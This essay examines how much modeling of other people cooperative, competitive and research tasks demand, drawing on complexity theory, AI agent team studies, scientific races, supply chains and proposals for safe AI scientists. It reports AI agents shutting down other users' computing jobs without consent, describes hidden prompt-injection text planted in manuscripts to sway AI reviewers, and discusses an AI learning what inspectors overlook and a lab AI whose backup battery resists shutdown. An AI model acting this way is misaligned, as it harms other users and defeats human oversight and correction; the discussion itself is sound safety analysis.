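Computer scientists have measured how the work of finding the best plan grows with the size of a problem for one agent, for several cooperating agents, and for competing teams. The problems they study have known rules and a limited number of steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) established the result for cooperating agents in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, and Goldsmith and Mundhenk added competing teams in *Competition adds complexity*.

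| Who is planning | Complexity class | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything relevant | P | The time needed grows moderately, as a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One agent that sees only part | PSPACE | The memory needed grows moderately, but known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Cooperating agents that each see a different part | NEXP | No method can be fast in every case, and exact methods probably take even longer than exponential time |
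| Two competing teams of such agents | NEXPᴺᴾ | At least as hard as the row above, and probably harder |

The jump in the third row occurs even though the agents share a goal and a single planner writes instructions for all of them. A lone agent can work out its best action from what it has seen so far, but a team member's best action also depends on what its partner will do, which depends on things only the partner has seen. The planner therefore has to compare sets of instructions that cover every possible history of actions and observations. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after ten steps, and the number of possible ten-step instruction sets for one agent has more than 105,000 digits.

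The proof by Bernstein and colleagues resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. It uses an enormous grid with rules about which tiles may go next to each other. Each agent learns the position of one square and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has been given. The team receives a penalty if the two answers couldn't belong to the same legal tiling. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, both agents must have the same complete, legal tiling in mind. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only need two tiles that fit.

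Full communication removes the cooperative penalty in general, because agents who share everything they see can act as one agent. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002) proves that they should share everything if communication is free. Less than full communication may not help in the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) found that adding direct or indirect communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem it studied.

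The same is true of a team with an opponent. If the teammates can communicate without restriction, the contest becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023). This is why self-play worked in Dota 2, a two-team video game in which the program's teammates shared all their information. Celli and Gatti (2017) showed in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* that without full communication, a team's losses can become arbitrarily large as the game grows.

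The table therefore doesn't show that cooperation is always harder than competition. Adding a rival team makes a cooperative problem even harder, but a contest between two individuals is in P when written as a matrix of moves and payoffs. Much of the difficulty comes from partners having separate information and remembering it. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that if each agent can respond only to what it sees at the moment, the cooperative problem drops to the same complexity class as the equivalent single-agent problem.

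These results also describe the worst cases and the exact optimum. Surgeons and nurses see different things and still work together, because they don't need the best possible plan and their training has ruled out most of the alternatives.

### Teams of AI agents

Developers now run teams of AI agents on shared projects, and two 2026 studies compared such teams with single agents. In the first, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same software task to one agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose.

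Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built software that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. The researchers traced most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem even when an agent did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap.

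On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. The other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points, and the same behaviors explained those gaps less well.

A programmer can sensibly look after one module and leave the rest to colleagues if somebody is checking the whole. To discover that nobody is, she has to think about what the others believe their jobs are. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work didn't reliably help. Appointing one programmer as safety lead and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best. A clear division of responsibility thus achieved much of what a better model of one's colleagues might have.

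The other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a limited resource. The users wanted different things, so the tasks were mixed-motive. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents, each serving one researcher, shared an overnight computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, the team 30 percent, and a team that couldn't communicate 7 percent. With one GPT model, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 82 to 25 percent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

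Teams also did worse than the coordinator at scheduling patients in a clinic, merging code before a deadline, and placing group orders and bookings. In the clinic, for four of the five models, teams that could only leave notes in shared records did at least as well as teams that could also send messages.

Some of the causes were mundane. In the group orders and bookings, one user always had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone had nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent completed the order or booking before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5 percent succeeded without any change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 percent. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3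 percent, compared with the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

Both studies show that agents that are competent alone can do badly together. They are weaker evidence that good teamwork requires a rich understanding of other minds, since checklists, priority orders and assigned roles fixed much of the problem. But somebody outside the team had to identify what was going wrong and write those rules. An agent joining strangers in a setting without rules would have to work out what the others knew and expected.

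### Evidence from brain evolution

Biologists have long argued about whether nature or other people did more to enlarge the human brain. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) modeled four kinds of challenge separately: an individual against nature, partners against nature, one individual against another, and one group against another. In the model, a growing female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain holds skills for obtaining energy, and her success can also depend on the skills of partners or rivals.

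The mix of challenges that best reproduced adult human brain and body size was about 60 percent individual against nature, 30 percent cooperation against nature, 10 percent competition between groups, and roughly zero competition between individuals. These percentages describe the challenges people faced, not how much each type contributed to brain growth. In this scenario, only the challenges faced alone against nature enlarge the brain. Cooperation shrinks it, because each individual can rely on her partner's skill and develop less of her own.

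In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) explains why competition has so little effect in the model. Rivals become more skilled too, so extra skill brings less benefit, whereas natural challenges don't evolve in response. He praises the method but notes that the model leaves out cultural dynamics, that some of its predictions are sensitive to details, and that it was built to explain only humans. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* uses a later version of the model and attributes brain expansion to more ecological challenges combined with learning that stays beneficial for longer, possibly because of accumulated culture. An earlier paper, *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, judged the evidence for ecological causes relatively weak, noting that climate and parasites were much less important than population density.

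The finding that cooperation shrinks brains is compatible with the idea that cooperation is mentally demanding. In the model, skill means skill at obtaining energy, and nothing represents what a partner knows or intends. The model suggests that cooperation can reduce how much each individual needs to know about the world, but it leaves open how much each needs to know about the others.

### Knowledge, habits, intentions and power

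A cooperator may have to model her partners' knowledge, habits and intentions. In Hanabi, she has to consider what her partners know because she sees cards that their holders can't. People trying to meet may need to know which station the others usually choose. CICERO had to predict what its partners intended to do before it could propose a joint attack. Any of these can matter when there is no rival, which weakens the claim that a task without a rival needs little strategic modeling. Libratus, by contrast, won a hard contest without modeling the knowledge, habits or intentions of the particular people it faced.

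None of the three is the same as understanding power. The rules of Hanabi fix what each player controls, so players can't gain power. Diplomacy players have to think about power because an ally who grows too strong may win alone, but for Diplodocus that power consists only of armies, fleets and supply centers. Diplodocus would fail Carlsmith's questions about computing power and the off switch, as AlphaGo does.

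The shared computing budget is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind. An agent there could shut down another user's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents shut down or cut back jobs without the other agent's consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without them. Someone confident that she knows what is best for a group has a reason to want control over it, even if she wishes everyone in it well. Power also still matters when a lead is appointed, because the other agents have to know whose decision counts.

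These agents controlled one night's computing on a shared account, which is far from power over people in general. How much they need to understand about control also depends on how the work is organized. If everyone knows who decides and trusts the arrangement, an agent can follow its role and keep track of what its colleagues know. But if nobody has settled who decides, an agent that wants the project to succeed has to consider who could take charge and whether it should do so itself.

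## How far science, engineering and logistics are free of rivals

Projects in science, engineering and logistics, the usual examples of open-ended tasks without rivals, can involve rivals in some decisions and not in others, because their technical problems come with a social setting. A protein's shape doesn't depend on how many laboratories are trying to determine it, but those laboratories compete with each other and with other researchers for credit, grants and space in journals. The test for each decision is whether other people's responses would change the best choice.

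### Racing to publish

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that the only property scientists have in a discovery is other people's recognition that they made it. That gives them a strong reason to care about being first. Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus, and Darwin was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript describing a theory very similar to his own unpublished one.

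Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, offers an unusual chance to measure how much scientists lose when a rival publishes first. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive keeps the structure hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams deposited structures of the same molecule before any of them could see a competitor's result. These races involved about 5 percent of all projects.

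Teams that lost were 2.6 percent less likely to publish, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations. The losing paper still got about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. The winner's share also depended on reputation, with well-known laboratories receiving 65 percent of the citations when they beat obscure ones, and obscure laboratories receiving only 46 percent when they beat well-known ones.

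The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, but it was 3 percent in the archive's records. They expected losing to reduce their citations by 59 percent, almost three times the measured penalty. The records leave out teams that gave up before depositing anything, so more than 5 percent of projects probably meet a rival at some point.

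A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examined how competition affects the work itself. Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began, such as the organism the protein came from, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

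To test whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, which are federally funded to cover a wide variety of proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality fell less steeply with importance in the structural-genomics groups. The difference suggests that competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. On the least important proteins, the structural-genomics groups and the other scientists did equally good work.

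The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. The planned time to finish a project was 17 months among those told that a rival was unlikely and 11 months among those told that one was likely. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality in the archive, but usually by repeating the experiments, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

So rivals change the best action even when the protein doesn't react. But choosing that action takes less strategic modeling than one might expect. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 2 percent more valuable, and losing the race would reduce its value by 21 percent. The team should keep working as long as its chance of losing that month is below 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. If it wrongly thinks that losing would reduce the value by 59 percent, it will stop once the chance exceeds 3.4 percent.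 The team can treat the rival much like a storm that strikes with some probability, and good records would help it more than modeling how the rival thinks.

That changes once rivals can see what the team is doing. If a team announces a promising result early, a competitor may hurry or copy its method. This is one reason 80 percent of the structural biologists surveyed rarely or never shared findings before publication. Grant applicants also compete, but they seldom see one another's proposals and mostly write for the panel.

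### Referees, paper mills and hidden text

Peer review has become more adversarial now that some referees use AI. In July 2025, Lin found 18 public manuscripts containing hidden instructions to review the paper favorably (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). The instructions were in white or microscopic type, which people would not notice but an AI model would read. Some defended the practice as a trap for referees who broke a ban on AI. Lin points out that a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the authors, such as one to review a different paper.

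Conference organizers have since set traps of that kind. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine learning conference ICML hid an instruction in every submission telling AI models to include two phrases in their reviews, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organizers caught 506 referees using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers linked to them. The trick is easy to evade and was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught mainly careless referees.

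The NeurIPS conference also hid instructions in papers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one referee initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. The organizers declined to discuss the method in detail because that would make it less effective. Refereeing thus fails the leak test, even when the paper's theorem would still be true if every plan were public.

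Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on such moves and countermoves. They found strong evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers and that institutions respond, but much less evidence of how authors then adapt, so accounts of the later rounds are still partly conjecture.

Paper mills, which fabricate research papers and sell them to people who need publications, have had longer to adapt. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, summarizes a study of them, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*. The number of suspected paper-mill articles per year was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific articles. One broker kept a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication. When an index dropped one of these journals,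 the broker quickly replaced it with another.

Richardson compares science to a game in which five players each have $10 to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and the players divide it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with $15. If one player keeps his $10, he ends up with $22 and the others with $12 each. On this account, science is a mixed-motive task, since everyone gains from honest work but each can gain more by letting others do it.

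The share of the literature that is fake remains uncertain. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles. The model flagged 9.87 percent of 2.6 million cancer papers as similar to those articles. Similarity does not prove fraud, and if the model wrongly flagged one genuine paper in twenty, nearly half of the flagged papers would be genuine.

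How much strategic modeling fraud requires also depends on a person's role. A journal editor has to deal with paper mills that study what gets accepted and change their papers accordingly. The mills want publications and don't care how a biologist looking for a promising protein uses them, so he can treat fake papers as contamination and repeat the key experiment before relying on one.

### A bridge, a charging plug and software under attack

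People can react to a bridge without becoming its designer's opponents. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it began to sway, and people crossing it adjusted their steps in ways that increased the sway. Engineers fixed the problem with dampers. They needed to know how people walk on a moving surface, but not what those people wanted or expected the engineers to do. Awarding a construction contract does require strategic modeling, because a builder may bid low in the hope of charging for changes later.

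A product's success in a standards war depends on other firms' choices. Suppose a carmaker's own charging plug would earn it $10 million if other makers adopted it and $2 million if they didn't, while switching to the others' plug would earn $7 million. A planner who treats the other makers' choices as fixed will switch. But if the others would adopt the carmaker's plug once it was free to use, giving the design away would earn $3 million more than switching, and that difference is the demand for strategic modeling. Tesla published its connector design in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 most large carmakers selling in North America had agreed to use it. Access to Tesla's large charging network was a major attraction, so a better plug alone might not have been enough.

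The best plug for a carmaker to build may therefore depend on what others will accept. An engineer could still design the plug from a brief that already set the current, size and price, but whoever wrote that brief would have to do the strategic work.

Software that thieves will attack is harder to divide this way. Some defenses work against everyone. If a programmer proves that no input can make a program read memory it shouldn't, the defense works no matter who supplies the input or why. But the proof doesn't stop a caller from persuading an employee to reset a password. To protect against that, the designer has to think about what a thief would try once easier attacks are blocked.

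### Trucks, beer and ammunition

A courier with 20 parcels can visit the addresses in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. Finding the shortest route can be very hard, but his choice does not change the addresses. If the list of deliveries is fixed and his route does not affect traffic, the task requires no strategic modeling.

A supply chain is different because its members react to each other's orders. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory player decides how much beer to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next business up the chain. They can't talk, deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. All four want to minimize the chain's total cost, so the game is a common-interest task.

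Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the game as an experiment. In the standard version, customer demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, yet players' orders swung widely. Such swings typically grow as they move up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own decisions had caused. They also failed to allow for beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, because he is still hungry.

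A simplified example shows how much damage this mistake can do. A retailer wants 12 cases of beer in stock, and each order takes four weeks to arrive. He has been selling and ordering four cases a week when sales jump to eight. Every week he orders what he has just sold plus whatever his stock is short of 12, ignoring the cases already on their way. His orders rise from 12 cases in the first week to 24 in the fourth, then fall to zero in the seventh. By the tenth week he has 52 cases in stock.

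If he counts the beer on its way, he orders 24 cases in the first week to refill the pipeline and eight every week after that, without modeling another person. His stock runs short for a while, returns to 12 cases in the fifth week and stays there.

The wholesaler may need to model the retailer, though. If he suddenly orders 24 cases and she takes this for the new level of demand, she will order far too much herself. She would do better to realize that he is refilling his pipeline and may pad later orders if she lets him run short. If he shared his sales figures, she might not need to model him.

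*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes the game as forcing players to build mental models of their partners, but the evidence suggests that this is only part of the difficulty. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Croson and Donohue told every player the distribution of customer demand and removed other ordinary business causes of the swings. The swings persisted, partly because players still undercounted beer they had ordered but not yet received. Uncertainty about partners also matters, since reducing the risk that partners would fail to coordinate significantly reduced the swings in other experiments.

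AI agents can now play the game well on average. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 students. In the best setup, which combined shared data, carefully written instructions and limits on what the agents could order, agents running on a small model had costs up to 80 percent lower than the student teams. But without further training, agents could order very differently from one run to the next even when customer demand was identical, and this variation increased further up the supply chain. Training them on the results of the whole chain improved reliability the most. None of these measures gives an agent an explicit model of its partners, though training on the chain's results may teach it something similar.

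The parts of a real supply chain belong to separate firms. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated chain, calls this a mixed-motive setting, since firms gain from sharing information but could also collude against customers. Sharing information can also lose a firm money. Suppose carrying a load costs a trucking company $900, and the shipper's next-best option costs $1,300. Any price in between leaves both better off, but if the trucking company learns about the $1,300, it can hold out for nearly all of the $400 difference. The shipper therefore has reason to keep that figure private, though it can safely share details such as the delivery address.

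Military planners call supply under attack contested logistics. An opponent can force them to change where they store supplies as well as the routes they use. Suppose an army can keep 100 tons of ammunition in one depot or divide it equally among ten. If every depot has a 1 percent chance of burning down by accident, the expected loss is one ton either way, and a single depot is cheaper to run. But an enemy who can find and destroy one depot will destroy 100 tons in the first case and 10 in the second. After Ukraine received longer-range rockets in 2022 and began hitting Russian ammunition depots, Russia dispersed its supplies and moved them farther from the front, which meant longer truck journeys. The people planning those depots could not have done it well without considering the enemy themselves.

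### One drug, from target to patient

Developing a drug usually takes more than a decade and combines most of these situations. Other people enter at different stages:

| Stage | Technical question | Whose responses matter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Would acting on this protein slow the disease? | Rival laboratories |
| Designing a molecule | Does it bind to the protein and survive in the body? | Almost nobody's, until it is time to file a patent |
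| Safety tests and manufacturing | Is it toxic, and can a factory make it pure? | Suppliers |
| Human trials | Does it work in people, and at what dose? | Volunteers, regulators and competitors |
| Approval | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Regulators |
| Sale and use | Do rare side effects appear? | Competitors, insurers, doctors and patients |

Rivals can affect the target stage without anyone at the company noticing. A chemist who wants to design a molecule around a protein's shape needs a detailed structure of the protein, with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better by one guideline. Hill and Stein found that about 35 percent of the structures from scientists outside the structural-genomics groups did not meet that guideline. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best structure falls short of it, although proteins that attract drug companies may also attract better structural work.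 The chemist can have the structure solved again without knowing which scientists were racing each other.

Designing the molecule is the part closest to a game against nature, except for deciding when to file the patent. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, so a company that files early uses up some of those years on testing, but if it waits, a competitor may file first. The choice of filing date need not change how the chemists work.

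Suppliers are usually partners, but they can cheat. In 2007 and 2008, a cheap substance that standard tests could not distinguish from the blood thinner heparin got into the drug's supply, and regulators linked the contaminated drug to dozens of deaths. As with the British bank's cash cards, guarding against accidents was not enough, and another person's response changed the chemistry the manufacturer had to do.

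Trial volunteers have aims of their own. In early trials of the AIDS drug AZT, some participants had their capsules analyzed to find out whether they were getting a placebo, and some shared pills so that everyone would get some of the drug. This was reasonable from their point of view, but it made the comparison between drug and placebo less reliable. A designer who expects such behavior can offer the drug to everyone after the trial, or compare it with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. If a competitor's drug is approved halfway through, volunteers have a reason to leave, and the designer has to reconsider the plan.

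Competition can also damage a trial through haste. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some participants in its COVID-19 vaccine trial half doses, an error that Hill and Stein attribute to extreme time pressure. Correcting the study would have required new volunteers. But the virus was a reason to hurry even without competitors, so rivalry can't have been the only cause of the haste.

Regulators respond to what a company submits, but they generally aren't trying to defeat it. They publish many of their requirements and discuss trial designs in advance, so a company can treat much of the process as a matter of meeting known rules. Some of those rules exist because companies behave strategically. For example, regulators expect a company to name a trial's main outcome beforehand, because otherwise it could pick whichever result made the drug look best. A company needs much less strategic modeling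 to follow this rule than regulators needed to devise it.

After approval, the company has to set a price while competitors and insurers react, which is a business problem more than a scientific one.

### Can people keep the social part for themselves?

On an optimistic reading, the social part of such projects is small and easy to separate from the rest. People could choose the target, file the patent, negotiate with suppliers and talk to regulators, while an AI worked on the molecule. The structural-genomics groups offer some support for this reading, because they did the same kind of laboratory work at least as well with much less concern for being first. Drug failures offer some support too. By common estimates, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because they don't work well enough or cause too much harm.

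The success of technical work depends on other people, but the technical worker doesn't always have to understand them. A good molecule helps nobody if volunteers leave the trial, the regulator rejects the evidence or no insurer will pay. Yet the chemist may be able to leave these problems to someone else, and even an approval that decides a project's fate may take only five minutes to obtain. How to divide the work depends on how often other people's responses would change a technical decision. They seldom change how a molecule should bind to a protein, but they can change a purity test, the comparison group in a trial or the size of an ammunition depot.

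The failure figures can't settle this. Companies drop some projects before human trials because a competitor is ahead, and a drug may fail for lack of effect because the company chose the dose too hastily. Researchers could get better evidence by going through the records of individual projects and identifying which technical decisions the team made or reversed because of a rival, supplier, volunteer or regulator.

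An experiment could test the division of labor directly. One group of technical teams would get a fixed brief with a budget, a deadline and a list of required tests. A second group would also get current information about everyone whose response might matter, and could plan around them. If people handled the outside dealings equally well for both groups, the difference in results would estimate how much strategic modeling the technical work demands. A third group could ask for changes to its brief during the project. If it matched the second group after a few changes, people could keep the outside dealings for themselves. If it needed a new brief every week, the people writing the briefs would in effect be doing much of the technical planning. A full drug program would take too long, but a company could try the experiment with battery cells, including buying the materials and getting a finished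 design approved.

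## Whether an AI that does research will come to model people and power anyway

What an AI understands about people depends on its training as well as its job, so it could understand them even if its research requires no strategic modeling. A chemist who designs molecules, for example, knows how to flatter a manager, what a competitor is and why people want money. She doesn't need any of this to design molecules, but she learned it growing up among people.

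Even if work without a rival needs little strategic modeling, an AI that does it may still understand people and power. It might have read about them in its training data. The argument's third step would then still hold, since the understanding didn't come from competence at the task, but that would be little reassurance. Or research might require such general problem-solving ability that an understanding of people and power comes with it, in which case the third step is false.

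### Three designs for an AI scientist

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal computations, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Without information about people, the model would lack most of what it would need to trick anyone. It should still be able to solve technical problems, and work on protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other use of advanced AI.

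Hubinger didn't think that ignorance of people would be enough to make a system safe. A model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still build another model that reasons about forbidden ones. STEM AI also couldn't help make other AI systems safe for people, because that work requires reasoning about people. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology but not safety work.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give a reason to want this kind of ignorance even when an AI has no bad aims. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system, and people who inspect the design before building it. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. They approve 54 good designs and 8 bad ones, so an approved design has an 87 percent chance of being good. If the AI learns what inspectors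 overlook and gets 90 percent of its bad designs approved too, they approve 54 good designs and 36 bad ones. An approved design then has a 60 percent chance of being good, the same as a design nobody inspected.

Kumar and Garrabrant would keep models of human preferences, thought and behavior out of an AI, including models of what people approve of. They expect such an AI could still do precisely specified work, such as proving theorems or manufacturing things atom by atom. They are less sure how to put it to good use, because somebody would have to turn each vague human wish into a specification that makes no reference to people. The tasks themselves can also give the AI information about people. A transit system is designed for passengers, and even a puzzle reflects the person who wrote it. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop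 models of people than one trained on human text and video.

Keeping an AI completely ignorant of people would also create a safety problem, because its developer would have to give up a lot of supervision. When people inspect an AI's reasoning and correct it, their corrections teach it something about them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different approach, called Scientist AI. The paper identifies intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals as the three ingredients of dangerous agency. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and greatly restricts the ability to act. One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Scientists could use these probabilities to choose experiments. The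 system would still understand people, including dishonest ones, without sharing their goals.

Ordinary language models learn to continue what people have written, and people write in pursuit of their own aims. The follow-up paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tries to keep those aims out by relabeling the data. If someone wrote that red is the best color, the system would learn that this person wrote it. For a factual claim, it would separately estimate whether the claim is true. Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward a prediction for what happened after its release. The paper then derives a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

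probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument is that *R* is small because causing a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated errors, which random variation is unlikely to produce, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

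The limit doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. According to the 2025 paper, someone could make an agent by repeatedly asking the system what to do next and telling it what happened. The 2026 paper gives requirements for relabeling the data but no finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so nobody yet knows how good Scientist AI would be at research.

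Scientist AI should be able to answer both of Carlsmith's test questions, including the one about the off switch. It would lack strategic awareness only because it makes no plans that could use the answer. A STEM AI that worked as intended couldn't answer the off-switch question. STEM AI can therefore succeed only if research is possible without knowledge of people, whereas Scientist AI requires only that research be possible without goals.

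### Why research may need general problem-solving

Barnett and Gillen (2024) cast doubt on both possibilities in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They consider projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. People can describe success in such a project, but they can't list the steps in advance, because finding them is most of the work. The obstacles are also hard to foresee and often unlike earlier ones. An experiment may contradict the theory behind it, or a calculation may need mathematics that nobody has developed.

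It is easier for an AI to keep a description of the result it wants, and work out a response that still leads to that result when an obstacle appears, than for a developer to give it a stored response to every obstacle. If a project had 20 stages and any of ten things could go wrong at each, there would be 100 billion billion possible sequences of problems, and the developer would have to anticipate all ten problems at each stage. Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI capable of such projects will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that it will behave as though it chooses actions for the outcomes they produce.

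They define this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells us about another:

*I*(actions; success | later state of the world) ≤ *ε*

The number *ε* is small, so once we know the outcome, learning what the AI did adds almost no information about whether it reached its goal. If the goal was to cure a patient's tumor, and the tumor is gone and the patient is well, the AI succeeded whichever drug it used. But we have to look at the AI's actions to see whether it kept a rule such as "never deceive a patient".

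An AI can have both goals and rules, as a chess player does. But Barnett and Gillen expect that a system that searches creatively for ways to reach an outcome will find loopholes in its rules. For example, it could obey a ban on false statements and still mislead people by leaving things out.

### Do the obstacles include people?

The argument so far is about outcomes, and it doesn't show that the AI must understand people. Barnett and Gillen reason that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. But a supplier who breaks a promise may not be the same kind of obstacle as a weld that cracks.

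They do expect human obstacles to come up. Someone designing a fusion rocket has to test the steel and, if it is poor, renegotiate with the supplier or find another one. An AI mathematician may have to invent new concepts so that people can follow its results. But the steps in the steel example require very different amounts of strategic modeling. Testing the steel is a game against nature, and finding another supplier may take only a price list. Renegotiating requires considering what the supplier wants and how he will respond, but the AI could hand that job to a person.

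To hand an obstacle to a colleague, the AI only has to recognize that it involves a person and describe the problem. The main drawback is delay. If one obstacle in fifty involves a person and a colleague deals with each within a day, the delays hardly matter in a three-year project. If one in three does, the AI will spend much of its time waiting, and its owners will be tempted to let it deal with suppliers itself. Barnett and Gillen expect a similar loss of speed if people have to direct what an AI learns during a project.

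Whether an AI learns to model people also depends on what its training rewards. A developer who rewards an AI for finished rockets also rewards it for getting past suppliers and inspectors, which isn't true if the reward is for designs that pass a physical test. An AI trained on physical tests might still turn out to be good at handling people, but we can't assume it will. KataGo was better at Go than any human and still misjudged a type of position that its training had left out.

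An AI could also learn something about power without learning anything about people. For example, an AI that runs a laboratory might find that its experiments fail whenever the electricity goes off, and install a backup battery. If someone later cuts the electricity to stop an experiment, the battery will keep it running, even though the AI never considered what that person wanted. This resistance is crude, because an AI that doesn't know about the person can't prepare for their next attempt. But it means that leaving people out of an AI's training wouldn't remove every danger that comes from learning to overcome obstacles.

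### Problems whose answers don't depend on the future

A critic in the online discussion of Barnett and Gillen's report raised a different objection, that an AI is dangerous in the most direct way only if it chooses an output for its effects on the world. An AI that learns from problems whose answers don't depend on such effects will probably learn to go straight from the data to the answer, because that is simpler. Searching for a formal proof is such a problem, because what people later do with the proof doesn't change whether each step is valid. A chess program does look ahead, but it considers only future positions on the board.

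The reply accepted both examples but denied that useful science is usually like them. A rocket design is good if it works when somebody builds it, and the developers of an AI that cures cancer can define success only by what happens to patients. The critic suggested that an engineering AI could choose designs for their effects in a simulation, perhaps one that leaves out details such as political opponents who might stop a reactor from being built. But an AI confined to a simulation can't deal with obstacles that its designers forgot to include, and according to the reply, the ability to deal with new obstacles matters most for usefulness.

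In battery research, both sides are partly right. A simulated cell has no suppliers or regulators, so an AI can improve it without thinking about anyone. But when a real cell swells in a way the simulation didn't predict, somebody has to find out why and correct the simulation. People can do this, but then the project can go only as fast as they do. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of the value of AI research would be lost by relying on people for this work.

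Mathematics avoids this trade-off. Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years, as an example of a large project. A project can therefore be enormous and full of surprises even when the correctness of its answer doesn't depend on events in the world.

### What specialized systems can do

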